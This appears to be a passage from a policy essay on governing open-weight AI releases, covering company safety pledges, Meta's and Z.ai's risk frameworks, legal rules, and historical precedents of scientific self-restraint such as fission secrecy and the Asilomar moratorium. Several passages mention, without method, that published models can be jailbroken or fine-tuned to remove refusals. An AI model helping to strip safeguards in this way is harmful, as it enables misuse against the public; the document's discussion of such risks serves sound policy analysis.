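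*Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) identified 82 instances in which developers' documentation for their models discussed malicious use or misuse. About 63 percent of these concerned harmful or offensive content. The warnings were typically short, often just a few bullet points. They may help a conscientious user, but an attacker can ignore them without consequence.

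Companies also argue that others have already released models that are just as dangerous. In *Gemma 2* (2024), the technical report on a family of open models, Google's researchers expected the release to have a "negligible effect" on overall risk because larger and more powerful open models already existed. This argument was reasonable for models well behind the leaders, and outsiders can test it, unlike a general belief in inevitability.

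### What companies have signed

Companies can make promises that volunteers cannot, because a company has officers who can commit it and a reputation that outlasts any one employee. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, require more restraint than any other international pledge. Signatories promised to define the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. Sixteen companies signed at first, and four more joined later.

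The table compares that pledge with two from July 2026: the industry letter supporting open weights and the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched three days later. The last column is based on the alliance's partner list as of late October 2026.

| Organisation | Seoul commitments | Open-weights letter | Open Secure AI Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mistral | Yes | Yes | Yes |
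| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes, joined later | Yes | Yes |
| Hugging Face | No | Yes | Yes |
| EleutherAI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | Yes, as Zhipu | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No |
| Moonshot | No | No | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | No |

In December 2024 DeepSeek joined Alibaba, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and other Chinese companies in a set of safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China. Zhipu has also signed the Seoul commitments. Of the two pledges, DeepSeek has signed only the Chinese one and Meta only the Seoul one. This matters if a developer will hold back only when its rivals have promised to do the same.

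The letter and the alliance have attracted far more signatories but require much less of them. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Google, which offer mostly closed models, could easily sign the letter because it didn't require them to publish or withhold anything. StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing from the alliance. By late October the alliance had more than 120 partners, but those three companies had still not joined.

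Partners in the Open Secure AI Alliance plan to develop and share open security tools. According to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, HPE is contributing to a system for verifying the identity of AI agents, and Microsoft has a program that uses several models to find and confirm software bugs. The announcement acknowledges that people can misuse open models and weaken their safeguards. It calls for "strong safeguards", clear rules against misuse and rigorous evaluation, but it doesn't commit any partner to withholding a capability. One partner, SpaceXAI, plans to publish the weights of its Grok models.

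Membership is better evidence that a member believes in open defence than that it would hold back a release. Signatories to the Seoul commitments do promise restraint, but the commitments set no common threshold and no penalty. In theoretical models, promises work much better when somebody can punish a signatory for breaking them.

### Green, yellow and red

In November 2026 Z.ai and Concordia AI offered developers their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. It sorts models into three zones by the risk that remains after safeguards, and recommends a different kind of release for each.

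| Zone | Risk | Recommended release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone removes the safeguards or retrains the model for harm | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of effects |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with safeguards by developers and hosts | Restrict or stage access, for instance through vetted researchers, gated downloads or the developer's own service |
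| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone release and reassess |

A developer decides where the boundaries between zones lie by considering together what the model can do, who might misuse it, where people will run it, and how well society can withstand the harm. The same model could therefore move to a lower-risk zone after hospitals improve their computer security, or to a higher-risk one if circumstances change. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, hosts, defenders and others have to respond.

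Concordia AI and Z.ai distinguish four groups of possible users. Ordinary users run models unmodified and at most use published jailbreaks. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on one machine, professional teams can alter it thoroughly, and the best-resourced groups have money and expertise comparable to those of the model's developer. Publishing the weights gives all four groups access at once, so Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones.

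This standard is stricter than the one many open developers have applied, since developers who follow it can't put a model in the green zone just because the official version refuses harmful requests.

The framework's weak point is its yellow zone, because Concordia AI and Z.ai do not specify how much must happen before a model can leave it. Staging reduces the danger only if something useful happens during the delay. The framework presents GLM-5.3 as an example of structured release, although the model's weights came out after only two weeks.

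The framework also leaves the boundaries to a "holistic judgment" and gives no combined score that an outsider could check. Yellow-zone models require "authorization", but the framework names no independent body to grant it. Its provisions are recommendations, and Z.ai faces no stated penalty for departing from them. They will face their first serious test if Z.ai's staff place a model in the red zone that the company wants to sell.

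### Meta's change of policy

Meta has published more detailed rules for itself. The Seoul signatories had promised to publish such documents by the Paris summit, and Meta released its first version shortly before it, on 3 February 2025. The second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dates from 7 April 2026 and covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of human control over AI.

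Meta softened two headline instructions, according to a change log. It changed "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" at the critical level of risk, and "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" at the high level. Meta may now proceed at either level if it has confirmed that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. For a closed model, those safeguards could include monitoring and account checks. For an open model, Meta has committed to considering attackers who can train it further, and few safeguards survive further training. If Meta applied the rule strictly, it might still have to keep most high-risk models closed.

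Meta also promises more thorough tests before it publishes weights. It will fine-tune a model on the dangerous subject to estimate the most the model could do, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The cyber tests begin with simple challenges, and a model may attempt each one ten times. If the model solves fewer than 75 percent of the challenges in every category, Meta rates its cyber risk as moderate or lower. (A model with a 13 percent chance of success on each independent attempt would solve a challenge about 75 percent of the time in ten tries, so this first test is fairly sensitive.) A model that reaches 75 percent in any category receives a provisional high rating, and Meta will not deploy it until harder tests are complete.

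One result that Meta says would confirm the high rating is breaking into a realistic corporate network without setting off standard alarms. Kimi K3's one success on the British government's undefended test network would not be enough to show this. Another is a working exploit for a critical flaw in widely used software. The browser exploit that Anthropic's researchers obtained with GLM-5.3 seems close to that, so under Meta's rules a similar model might have needed safeguards that would keep working after it was published.

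The biology criteria are easier to meet. As an illustration, Meta would want a high-risk model to refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time on a test of dangerous biological requests, and at least 40 percent of the time under typical attacks, which still allows unsafe answers to as many as 60 percent of the attacked requests. Meta may demand more for riskier releases. It would need to for open weights, since an attacker can retry a request unmonitored on his own machine until it works.

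### When a rival releases first

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 explicitly allowed the company to relax its own safety requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

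These conditions would make it harder for OpenAI to use a rival as an excuse to loosen its safeguards. They suit a closed developer best, because it can tighten its safeguards again if the rival reforms. An open developer that publishes a model in response to someone else's release can't take it back if the situation changes.

Meta's framework has no explicit clause of this kind, though it allows the company to reconsider safeguards as "industry practices evolve". A change in the framework's wording may matter more. Meta previously asked mainly whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so once a rival had published something equally capable, Meta could have argued that its own model was no longer unique. It now mainly asks whether the model would "substantially contribute" to such an attack, which could be true even if ten other models would contribute as much. Part of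 the definition of critical risk still uses the older phrase.

Meta made its triggers stricter in the same revision that made their consequences more flexible. It also defines the catastrophes it covers as ones that people could not bring about with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI", so competitors' models do not raise the baseline. But in uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task, Meta's definition lets the comparison group use existing AI models. A good rival model would then make Meta's look less dangerous. The two baselines could lead to different conclusions about the same release, and Meta does not explain which would prevail.

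The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai has a similar tension. It advises developers to set lower thresholds for open models, but also to judge a release by its marginal risk. A developer could use the second principle to justify matching GLM-5.3's abilities, since anyone can already download that model. Concordia AI and Z.ai try to limit this by asking developers to check periodically whether many small increases in risk have changed the threshold.

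### Checking the promises

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, has compared companies' practices in its AI Safety Index. For the July 2025 edition, outside experts graded seven companies on 33 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing.

| Company | Main approach in July 2025 | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|
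| Anthropic | Closed | C+ |
| OpenAI | Closed | C |
| Google DeepMind | Mostly closed | C− |
| xAI | Mostly closed | D |
| Meta | Open-weight | D |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | Open-weight | F |
| DeepSeek | Open-weight | F |

The open-weight companies did badly, but xAI's low grade shows that keeping models closed does not guarantee a good score. The index relied heavily on what companies had published or told the institute, so it may have underrated firms that do safety work without describing it in English. It also predates Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 and the framework Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI. It measured general safety practice, which is broader than keeping a particular promise.

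Outsiders can make narrower checks where a company has committed to something visible. Meta promises to publish a preparedness report with each major release, giving its test results, safeguards and reasons for going ahead. It also promises to update the report when a model's circumstances change materially, such as when it moves from closed deployment to open release. If Meta publishes Muse Spark's weights as promised, outsiders can check whether Meta updates the report and includes the fine-tuning tests that the framework requires for open weights.

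Readers of Meta's reports could confirm that the company followed its procedure, but not that its deployment decision was right. Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk level before safeguards, and either of them can approve deployment. Employees can report violations confidentially, and the board oversees compliance, but no outside body can stop a release. Meta may also remove trade secrets from its reports.

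### Where the law applies

Some of these promises now have legal force. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, applies to developers of open or closed models that train with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and can be fined if they don't follow it. But the law leaves the content largely to the company, which may revise its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification. California could therefore hold Meta to the rules it wrote in April 2026, but could not have prevented the company from replacing "Stop".

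The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if they pose systemic risk. The law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of such models must run evaluations and adversarial tests, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft or tampering. The Act covers foreign companies that offer models in the EU, so it can apply to Z.ai as well as to Mistral. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Meta declined to sign it in July 2025 but must still comply with the Act.

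China's binding rules on generative AI mainly cover services offered to the public inside the country, so they apply more clearly to Z.ai's own chatbot than to a copy of its weights running abroad. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes separate guidance from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. The committee recommends that model providers and open-source communities write shared rules, tell users about risks and specify prohibited uses. Its recommendations do not forbid a developer from publishing a dangerous model.

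Independent modifiers mostly fall outside all of this. Under European rules, someone who alters a model can become legally responsible as its provider only if the change is significant. In July 2025, the European Commission issued guidelines that suggested a rough test: a change is significant if it takes more than a third of the computing used for the original training. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, as did even the long attack on the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models.

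A hobbyist who posts a stripped copy also earns far too little for California's law to apply and has signed no pledge. Other laws may punish people who use the copy for fraud or abuse. Until someone does, the only rules likely to affect the hobbyist are those of the site hosting the file.

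## Scientists who agreed to hold back: fission, recombinant DNA, influenza and genome editing

Scientists have agreed several times to withhold results or stop certain experiments when no law required it. Some of these episodes ended long ago, so historians can tell who complied, who refused and what the refusals led to. The scientists had advantages that open-weight developers mostly lack, including small fields, common funders and a few journals in which everyone wanted to publish.

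### Nuclear fission, 1939–1940

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. In a chain reaction, each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split other nuclei. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, recounts that Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Britain's leading physicists thought, correctly at the time, that his reaction was unworkable, and they suspected that he wanted money from the patent.

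News that uranium could split reached New York in January 1939. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret. "Nuts!" Fermi replied. Both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi wanted to play down an unlikely possibility, and Szilard wanted to assume the worst and prepare for it.

A chain reaction was possible only if each fission released enough neutrons. Two groups were measuring this, one at Columbia and one in Paris under Frédéric Joliot. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject, and promised to cable if his colleagues decided anything. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the Paris group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

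The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but accepted the majority's view and asked the journal to wait. When he learned of the French publication, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed because nobody had yet published the key figure, the number of neutrons per fission.

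On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Joliot's collaborator Hans Halban with a more definite plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who discovered what first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers. Niels Bohr also agreed, although he doubted that fission would produce a bomb or that physicists could keep the secret.

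Joliot refused the proposal. His team first replied that it was "very reasonable" but too late, because an American news service had already reported neutrons from uranium. Szilard answered that the report concerned a harmless side effect and asked again, but Joliot replied that he wanted to publish.

Joliot believed in the open exchange of science across borders, but his team also had practical reasons. They doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact, which seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. If somebody else published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also doubted that manuscripts circulating in four countries would be kept from the Germans and Soviets, and they thought a bomb was many years away. Joliot's reasoning resembles that of a self-interested developer who expects someone else to release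 an equivalent model anyway. Weart suggests that the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

Columbia then allowed its papers to be published. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, above the true value of about 2.5. According to Weart, that paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, which began supporting research into nuclear energy. The paper may have had a similar effect in the Soviet Union. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, also attributes the collapse of self-censorship largely to Joliot's refusal.

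### The American publication committee

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission once war began in September 1939, but Americans kept publishing. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactor design in February 1940. That spring, Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping this secret, but agreed when George Pegram, the physicist who oversaw the Columbia group's affairs, later asked him to.

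German scientists later measured carbon, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. We can't know, but few other episodes offer such good evidence that withholding a single result mattered.

The next leak came in June 1940, when Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley published the first step in making plutonium, not realising that it was connected to fission and might need to be kept secret. Szilard had already persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting the remaining steps. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested about the Berkeley paper.

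Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had meanwhile become chairman of a subcommittee on uranium publications under the National Academy of Sciences. He wrote to journal editors proposing that they send him papers on fission before printing them. His group would circulate sensitive papers to a limited number of researchers and expected to publish them eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks, the group controlled all American publication on fission, without any government participation. Bernstein notes in *Secrets* that details of the discovery of plutonium in December 1940 were not published until after the war.

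Breit asked for much the same thing as Szilard, but he had an official position and a way to protect scientists' credit for their work. By then, other countries at war had stopped publishing, and France was collapsing. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

### What the silence gave away

Outsiders noticed the restrictions. TIME reported that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because so little new research was not secret. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium can split spontaneously, was serving in the air force when he looked for recent work on fission. According to the Linda Hall Library, he found that nobody in Britain, America or Germany had published anything on it for two years. He concluded that these countries were working on a bomb, and in 1942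 he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet programme.

Historians and participants disagree about how much Flerov's letters mattered. The biographical entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* cites the recollection of Sergei Kaftanov, the official responsible for wartime science, that they were an essential factor. It also lists an article about distorted versions of the letters circulating. The Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw them.

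Soviet leaders had better evidence than the missing papers. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says that a spy's copy of Britain's report on building an atomic bomb reached Moscow in October 1941. Nobody acted on it, partly because the head of the secret police suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a research project in September 1942, after separate information about German work reached him. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) attributes that decision to scientists' advice, supported by intelligence. Flerov's inference from the missing papers was sound, but it was probably a supporting clue.

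Holloway also describes a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, published before the silence, though he had wondered whether he should. It gave a method for calculating critical mass, the amount of material needed to sustain a chain reaction. Peierls and Otto Frisch used the method to conclude that a bomb would need kilograms of enriched uranium instead of tons. Two Soviet physicists used the same paper to get a figure of 10 kilograms.

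### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making recombinant DNA. They usually copied it inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, so they worried that a dangerous gene might spread to people or other bacteria. Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the problem, and Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, chaired the resulting committee.

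In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists worldwide to join them in deferring certain experiments. These would give bacteria new combinations of antibiotic resistance or the ability to make new toxins, or would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could replicate on its own. They asked only for careful thought before experiments with other animal DNA. They admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that the delay would mean losing some worthwhile research. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder, to draw up guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

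The eleven signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had pioneered the technique. They were giving up experiments they could have done themselves, whereas Szilard had mostly been asking better-placed physicists to hold back. They also asked only for a halt to a few kinds of experiment, with a meeting to review it within months.

Many scientists protested against the moratorium, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as "universally observed" and the first in the history of science. TIME's *Doomsday* names only one precedent for this self-policing, the physicists' appeal of 1939. The claim of universal observance can only cover laboratories whose work outsiders could see. In the same years, the Soviet Union was building a secret biological weapons programme, whose scientists later engineered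 bacteria to resist antibiotics.

About 150 people, a third of them from outside the United States, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They replaced the halt with graded precautions. Riskier experiments would require more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous would still have to wait. NIH issued detailed guidelines in mid-1976. Forty-nine biologists had complained that an earlier draft diluted the precautions agreed at Asilomar, and the final version was stricter.

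From then on, a university scientist who broke the rules could lose NIH funding, but this did not guarantee compliance. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a carrier molecule before NIH had certified it. A rival Harvard team took its insulin work to a secure British military laboratory in 1978 to comply with the rules.

Companies that took no NIH money could choose whether to comply with the guidelines. They generally said they did, partly because they feared legislation, but outsiders had limited means of checking. Commercial interest had begun early. Stanford filed for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. Genentech assembled its first human genes chemically, a method the guidelines restricted less than copying DNA from human cells.

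Britain set up its own system, and several other industrial countries adopted broadly similar rules. These countries relaxed their rules at about the same time as the United States, in the early 1980s, after the feared hazards had failed to appear. The precautions probably delayed the research by two or three years at most.

### H5N1 influenza, 2011–2017

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely passed from person to person. That December an advisory board to the US government recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the findings without the details needed to repeat the experiments.

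The papers were never redacted. The editors wanted a way to give the full versions to researchers and health officials who needed them, but none existed. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication. In March the advisory board examined revised papers and reversed its position, voting unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. Both were in print by the end of June.

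A pause on further experiments went better. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including both team leaders, announced they would stop such work for 60 days. They extended the pause and ended it after a year, saying governments had had time to review their policies. Researchers in the United States, or working abroad with American funding, still had to wait for official rules. The researchers who could most easily have broken the pause had signed it, and public funders supported most of the field. But the signatories also decided when it ended, and many critics thought the work should not resume.

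In October 2014, after accidents with dangerous microbes at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding new experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It asked privately funded researchers to stop voluntarily. The funding pause lasted until December 2017, when officials introduced a special review for such proposals.

In *Self-Regulation of Science*, Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) list that funding pause among the signs that scientists cannot regulate themselves, but then use the history of the recombinant DNA guidelines to argue that scientists can. The example is less encouraging for open-weight developers than it sounds, because a funder took over enforcement within two years of Berg's letter.

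### Germline editing, 2015–2018

Editing an embryo's genes changes every cell of the resulting child and can affect later generations. CRISPR, a cheap method of cutting DNA at a chosen place, made such editing practical enough to cause concern. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety problems were resolved and there was broad social agreement. They did not object to laboratory research. David Baltimore, who had signed Berg's letter, chaired the organising committee, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences co-hosted the summit.

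In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. He had recruited couples and worked in secret, though several foreign scientists knew of his plans and did not stop him. Almost all his colleagues condemned him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

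He Jiankui chose to act outside the agreement, even though China's leading scientific body had helped to organise the summit. The summit's statement made nobody responsible for monitoring clinics, and a fertility laboratory can implant an embryo without a large grant or a journal's approval. His punishment probably deterred imitators. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced similar plans in 2019, Russia's health ministry called them premature. But by 2025 American start-ups were raising money to study embryo editing, saying that they would establish safety first.

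### Mirror life, from 2024

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed versions, and known life builds its proteins and DNA from only one version of each. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would all be reversed. Immune systems might not recognise these bacteria, and predators might be unable to eat them. The scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away. They asked laboratories not to try to make one and funders not to pay for the work.

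Some of them had been interested in making mirror cells themselves. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had worked towards one but gave up the research. In 2025 researchers met in Paris and Manchester to discuss which work to rule out. They largely agreed about whole organisms but not about intermediate steps, such as making a mirror ribosome, the machinery that would assemble mirror proteins. A mirror ribosome could help produce long-lasting drugs but would also bring a mirror cell closer. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror enzymes, argued against stopping work on mirror molecules.

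This is about the easiest time to agree, because nobody has to give up a finished product and no company depends on one. Compliance so far is also weak evidence, since a laboratory that ignored the warning could not yet have built the organism.

### Why some pauses held

| Case | Groups able to act | Shared funders and journals | Cost of waiting | Whether others could see a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
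| Fission, 1939 | Two making the key measurement | Journals, but no common funder | Credit and reactor funding | Yes, if the physicists published |
| Recombinant DNA | Dozens, and growing | Strong in universities | Months at first, then costly precautions | Mostly, but not in secret programmes |
| H5N1 | Perhaps a few dozen | Strong | About a year of research | Usually only on publication |
| Germline editing | Many laboratories and clinics | Weak over clinics | Low for most, fame for the first | Only after the births |
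| Mirror life | None yet | Strong so far | Low at present | Probably early, through funding and papers |

The 1939 plan failed despite having few participants, although the unilateralist's curse is weaker in small groups. Joliot had no funder in common with Szilard and little reason to trust him. The moratorium on recombinant DNA covered many more people and held, as far as is publicly known, because leaders of the field gave something up first and most of the others depended on the same institutions. These are only five cases, and they are not independent. For example, Berg, who led the call for the recombinant DNA moratorium, also joined a 2019 call for a moratorium on germline editing.

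### How far published weights are similar

Neither a published paper nor a released set of weights can be recalled, and the unilateralist's curse applies to both. Holding back can also give rivals information. Flerov had to infer what he could from a gap in the journals, but Z.ai told every competitor which method worked when it explained that it was delaying GLM-5.3 because post-training had improved the model's hacking so quickly.

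However, physicists who learned from the French paper that a reactor might be possible still needed uranium, money and years of work. A biologist who reads about a virus needs a laboratory and materials, and some DNA manufacturers screen their orders. Someone who downloads GLM-5.3 has the finished system. But weights reveal less than a paper does about how to build the next system, so publishing them spreads the use of an ability more than the knowledge behind it.

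Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe compared AI research with other fields in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They warned that openness may not help defenders in AI as it often does in computer security, where a published flaw can usually be patched. Whether openness helps depends on who can use the information, whether a fix exists, and whether people can spread that fix. By that test, software and biology again need different publication rules.

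Katja Grace studied Asilomar for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wanted to learn from it about risks from AI. Recombinant DNA was then only a few years old and progressing quickly, much like today's models. But biologists could resume most of their work inside secure laboratories, which made the halt much easier to accept. The nearest equivalent for a model is to keep it on the developer's own servers, but an open-weight developer would then have to give up releasing the weights, which is what it set out to do.

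Scientists also had careers to protect. A biologist who defied the Asilomar guidelines risked losing grants, publications and the respect of the peers who would review their next grant application. Similar pressure might work on Z.ai or Meta, but it would have little effect on someone who modifies models anonymously.

Weisskopf and Breit's arrangement for credit might transfer better. Physicists could hold back a paper and still prove they had made the discovery first. An open-weight developer could keep its weights private while an outside body tested the model and published the date and scores. That would preserve some of the prestige of being first, but it would not bring in the users a free model attracts.

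## Trades and technical communities with non-members: chemicals, DNA synthesis, software flaws and printed guns

The scientists who paused their work mostly shared funders and journals with the colleagues they asked to join them. Companies and hobbyists rarely have such ties. A trade association writes its rules knowing that some competitors will never sign them, and anyone who dislikes a website's rules can start another. The makers of chemicals, synthetic DNA, software and gun designs have tried voluntary rules under these conditions, with very different results.

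### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the whole industry's reputation suffered. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Industry polls found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

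The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which covered more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to set up procedures but did not specify what results they had to achieve. For example, members had to keep reducing their waste, but they chose their own targets and could comply by using less office paper. They also graded their own progress each year. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It could expel persistent offenders, but it expelled nobody in the programme's first decade.

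King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care made its members cleaner. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories above a certain size must send to the Environmental Protection Agency, with data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. Of these firms, 130 took part in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

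King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit each year, and measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below that estimate. This kept members from being rated as dirtier just because they ran bigger plants.

Members were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began, and afterwards they improved no faster than non-members. In the simpler analyses they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but so few firms joined or left that this test rested on little data. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had done harm. They acknowledged that members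 might have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look worse at the start.

The whole industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period. Progress sped up after 1990, but only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn the attention of campaigners and other outsiders to the companies that had not joined. If so, it changed non-members' behaviour more than members', though not because non-members had accepted the rules.

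### Fewer accidents, but no less pollution

Later studies used different methods to account for firms choosing whether to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. This is a stronger finding against Responsible Care than King and Lenox's.

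The same two economists found that the programme did prevent accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69 percent. Another method gave a much smaller estimate, 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which was still worth about $180 million a year in avoided losses.

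The two results are compatible. An explosion can destroy a company's own plant and kill its own workers, whereas the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. Members may therefore have worked much harder on the codes that protected them than on the others. An open-weight developer likewise has more reason to prevent accidents on its own systems than misuse by strangers.

From 2005 the association required members to be certified by outside auditors. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that his research with Lenox helped bring about this and other reforms, and that they seemed to have had a positive effect. But in a later study, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme from 1996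 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. In another later study, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) found no significant effect on accidents. This may be because the original codes described management practices, and an auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure without checking whether it works.

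Companies had reasons to stay in Responsible Care even if it did not make them cleaner. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) found that an accident at one chemical company harmed other companies more after a major industry crisis, and less once Responsible Care existed. In *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, Lenox (2006) found evidence that firms took part to maintain this general benefit, not to gain something that only members received. But as Jennifer Nash points out in a study of trade associations' environmental codes, a firm can enjoy many of an association's benefits without joining. Large, well-known companies were in effect paying to maintain a reputation that non-members shared.

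A shared reputation can lead companies to cooperate, but they can protect it by improving public relations without fixing the underlying problem. Open-weight developers who fear a ban face the same temptation.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, judged it highly successful. It had far fewer members than Responsible Care, they hardly competed with each other, and a government regulator backed it. The institute twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

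### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists often order DNA from companies that build it to a sequence the customer supplies. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) recounts that in 2006 a Guardian reporter had a piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a London address. In November 2009 the five largest suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Under its protocol, members compare the whole sequence of every gene order with a database of regulated pathogens and check that the customer is legitimate, according to Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. In a later version of the protocol, they commit not to make any DNA whose closest match is the smallpox virus.

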